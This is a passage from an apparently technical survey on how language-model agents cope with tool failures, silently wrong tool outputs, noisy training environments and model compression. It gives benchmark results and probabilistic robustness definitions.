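| Original with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Giving the agent an explicit model of the errors helped more than training it on them. The training also transferred poorly to a set of airline tasks, where it raised success by 2.7 points alone and by 9.0 points when combined with a memory written for those tasks. However, the program updated that memory with the true outcome after each test task, an advantage that a deployed agent may lack.

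Retrying can also do harm. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed, so an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. RESPLAN's assumption that a failed action changes nothing would be unsafe here.

### Wrong answers that look right

A tool can also return a plausible but wrong answer, such as an out-of-date price. The action then works but the observation is wrong, which is mathematically the harder kind of error. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared these silent errors with explicit error messages on the ToolMaze benchmark. Temporary faults affected only the first call, while permanent ones lasted for the rest of the task. The table shows success rates for two of the nine models, with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible failures.

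| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong answer, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answer, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that neither larger models nor prompting solves the problem, but the warning still helped a great deal and did little harm when nothing went wrong. The warning is in effect a very crude model of the perturbation, without error rates or a list of faulty tools.

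Kraishan measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, so the rate for wrong values overstates how often they detected the fault. Models with a separate reasoning stage noticed fewer faults than similar models without one. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered no more often.

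In Kraishan's tests, adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference to how often it noticed faults. This seems to conflict with ToolMaze, where the warning helped, but the two studies' prompts asked for different things, and Kraishan tested the line on only two versions of one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Language-model agents can notice an execution error and still fail to recover from it. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed ten models at the same points in recorded e-commerce tasks, where the last result was either correct, silently wrong or an explicit error. Silent errors roughly halved the success rate, a larger drop than explicit errors caused. Many agents didn't recognise the wrong value, and those that did often failed to fetch the value again. Some fetched the right value but didn't use it in the final answer. Adding a checking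 step made agents notice errors and refetch values more often, but produced only a limited gain in success.

Other stress tests also found that observations are a weak point. Across 15,456 cases in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), altered tool outputs did the most damage, and high success under normal conditions did not predict robustness. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) traces failures mainly to agents missing anomalies and recovering poorly, rather than to too few tool calls or too little computation.

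Even the position of an error message affects how models respond. Woo and colleagues gave open models the same text in different places. When the message stayed in the tool's reply, five of six models correctly repeated the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. Restating the error in a new user message with one sentence of advice raised success on ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. A program that knew the exact type of fault did better still.

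In Llama models, deleting the failed call from the record caused severe failures in deciding when to stop, even though deletion might seem a good way to keep one mistake from encouraging others. Keeping the failed call and adding the new message avoided these failures.

### Practising with unreliable tools

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents in disturbed environments. A second language model made simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. It also made tools fail, cut their answers short, or add misleading or unnecessary information.

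The agent makes 64 attempts at each training task, and at most half of them contain noise. The algorithm compares noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, so failures caused by noise aren't attributed to the agent's decisions. Training starts without noise. The noise becomes more frequent and more severe whenever the success rates of clean and noisy attempts come within five percentage points. OpenAI's robot-hand training similarly widened its randomization ranges.

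The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-8B on simulated food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Without noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.5% | 22.3% |

The full method almost closed the performance gap between the clean and noisy tests. Including clean attempts in training was essential, because an agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse than one trained without noise, even in the noisy test. Raising the difficulty gradually mattered much less.

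The training prepared the agent for roughly the kinds of noise it met in the test, so these results don't show protection against unforeseen errors. The noisy test comes from AgentNoiseBench, which some of the same researchers helped to build, and like the training it combines user noise with tool noise.

### Compressed models

Operators often compress a model by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Neither usually does much harm in tasks such as answering a single question, but an agent that takes many steps can be far more fragile. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to buy products in a simulated shop called WebShop. Its success rate fell from 57.0% to 2.3% after they pruned 20% of the channels (the intermediate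 numbers computed for each token) in its feed-forward layers.

In one of their examples, from the text-based household simulation ALFWorld, a disturbed model left out the tags that mark a command, so the program ignored the command. Constrained decoding could prevent that by enforcing the format. In another, from WebShop, a quantised model had chosen the right colour and size of a blouse but then clicked "xx-large" another 11 times instead of buying it. Enforcing the format wouldn't help here because each click was valid. The page never changed, and the model repeated the same mistake, unlike an agent with independent trembles.

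Wang and colleagues define robustness in terms of probability. Let J(ξ) be the policy's expected return under a perturbation ξ of the model, and let J̄ be the average of J(ξ) over a given distribution of perturbations, none larger than δ. The policy is robust if

Pr[J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε] ≥ 1 − β.

With β = 5%, at most one perturbation in twenty may push the return more than ε below the average return under perturbation. The definition measures consistency rather than quality, because it compares the return with that average and not with the return of the intact model. An agent that always fails satisfies it, so training must also raise the average.

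A training update can raise the average return but make the policy worse under some perturbations. Let m be a lower bound on the average improvement from an update, and v an upper bound on how much the improvement varies (its variance) across perturbations. The update is harmless with probability at least 1 − β if

m ≥ √((1 − β)v / β).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far below its mean. For β = 10%, the average improvement must be at least three times √v. The researchers also proved that a series of such updates leads towards robust policies. However, they assume that the starting policy's return varies so little that the policy is already robust by their definition. The theorem therefore shows that training can preserve robustness while raising the average return, but not that it can create robustness.

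Since they don't know which perturbation the model will meet in use, Wang and colleagues train with Gaussian noise as a stand-in. For this kind of noise, the variance of the estimated improvement is at most

Σ σᵢ² × Sᵢ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on channel i, and Sᵢ measures how sensitive the estimate is to that channel. The method, stable perturbation-robust policy optimisation, keeps this sum small by making σᵢ proportional to 1/√Sᵢ. A channel with four times the sensitivity score gets half as much noise. The noise also grows when the policy seems to have more room to improve.

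The researchers compared their method with training without noise, training with equal noise on every channel, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which Lee and Yoon used to find flat optima. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Test | No noise | Equal noise | Sharpness-aware | Less noise on sensitive channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, intact model | 57.0% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
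| WebShop, 20% of channels pruned | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| WebShop, 6-bit weights | 45.2% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 55.7% |
| WebShop, 4-bit weights | 9.6% | 9.9% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| ALFWorld, intact model | 87.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 91.9% |
| ALFWorld, 20% of channels pruned | 41.7% | 23.7% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| ALFWorld, 6-bit weights | 87.0% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| ALFWorld, 4-bit weights | 47.8% | 39.2% | 59.6% | 48.1% |

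Gaussian noise worked well as a stand-in for 6-bit compression on WebShop, where the new method kept 93% of its original success rate, compared with 79% for training without noise. It brought no real benefit at 4 bits. With 10% of the channels pruned, success rose from 30.1% to 43.9%. The method also helped against heavy pruning, but the WebShop agent still lost four-fifths of its success rate. Gaussian noise is therefore a reasonable substitute for mild compression but a poor one for severe compression. Its distribution across channels also matters, since equal noise on every channel was usually worse than no noise on WebShop.

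Pruning also partly resembles the noise added in training. The test removes the channels with the lowest importance scores, which measure almost the same thing as Sᵢ, so the pruned channels tend to be the ones that received the most noise. Quantisation is a better test of an unforeseen change because it alters weights throughout the network, including the attention layers, which received no noise in training.

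The method needs a well-chosen noise level. On WebShop, a base level of 0.2 gave the best results, while 0.1 and 0.3 both left the 6-bit model with a success rate of about 39%, lower than when it was trained without noise. The intact model also did best at 0.2, so a designer could have found this level without testing a compressed model. Each training step took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as without noise.

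### Which ideas carry over from control?

Many methods for robots limit a disturbance by its size, which makes sense for a motor because a slightly wrong force usually has a slightly wrong effect. In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing "transfer $100" to "transfer $1000" adds one character but multiplies the amount by ten, while "buy the red shirt" and "purchase the shirt in red" differ in most of their wording but mean the same thing. The bounded disturbances of Nie and colleagues and the noisy adversary of Tessler and colleagues therefore have no direct counterpart in written actions. Lee and Yoon's proof doesn't apply either, because it relies on a shift in the network's parameters having the same effect as a shift in a numerical action.

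Ideas that don't require a measure of distance between actions are easier to apply to language-model agents. Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic adversary requires only the probability that another action replaces the intended one. The trembling-hand score requires only probabilities and values, although an agent can write far too many different texts to list them all. Counting failures also works, because a planner can look for a sequence of tool calls that still succeeds if any k tools fail. The planner would need information about which tools can replace each other, which Chen, Nguyen and colleagues include in their agent's memory.

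Text agents have one natural measure of a small change, the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Suppose compressing an agent moves at most 1% of the probability at each step. One can then pair the random draws of the original and compressed agents so that they write the same action at least 99% of the time, as long as their histories match. Over 50 steps, the two agents behave identically with a probability of at least 60%. The 1% limit is strict because an action may consist of 20 tokens, each of which could then shift by only about 0.05%.

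An operator who compresses a model can measure this shift or test the compressed agent before using it. The perturbation is unknown mainly to a developer who releases a model for others to compress. Tool failures are harder to test for in advance, since a service can change after the agent is in use.
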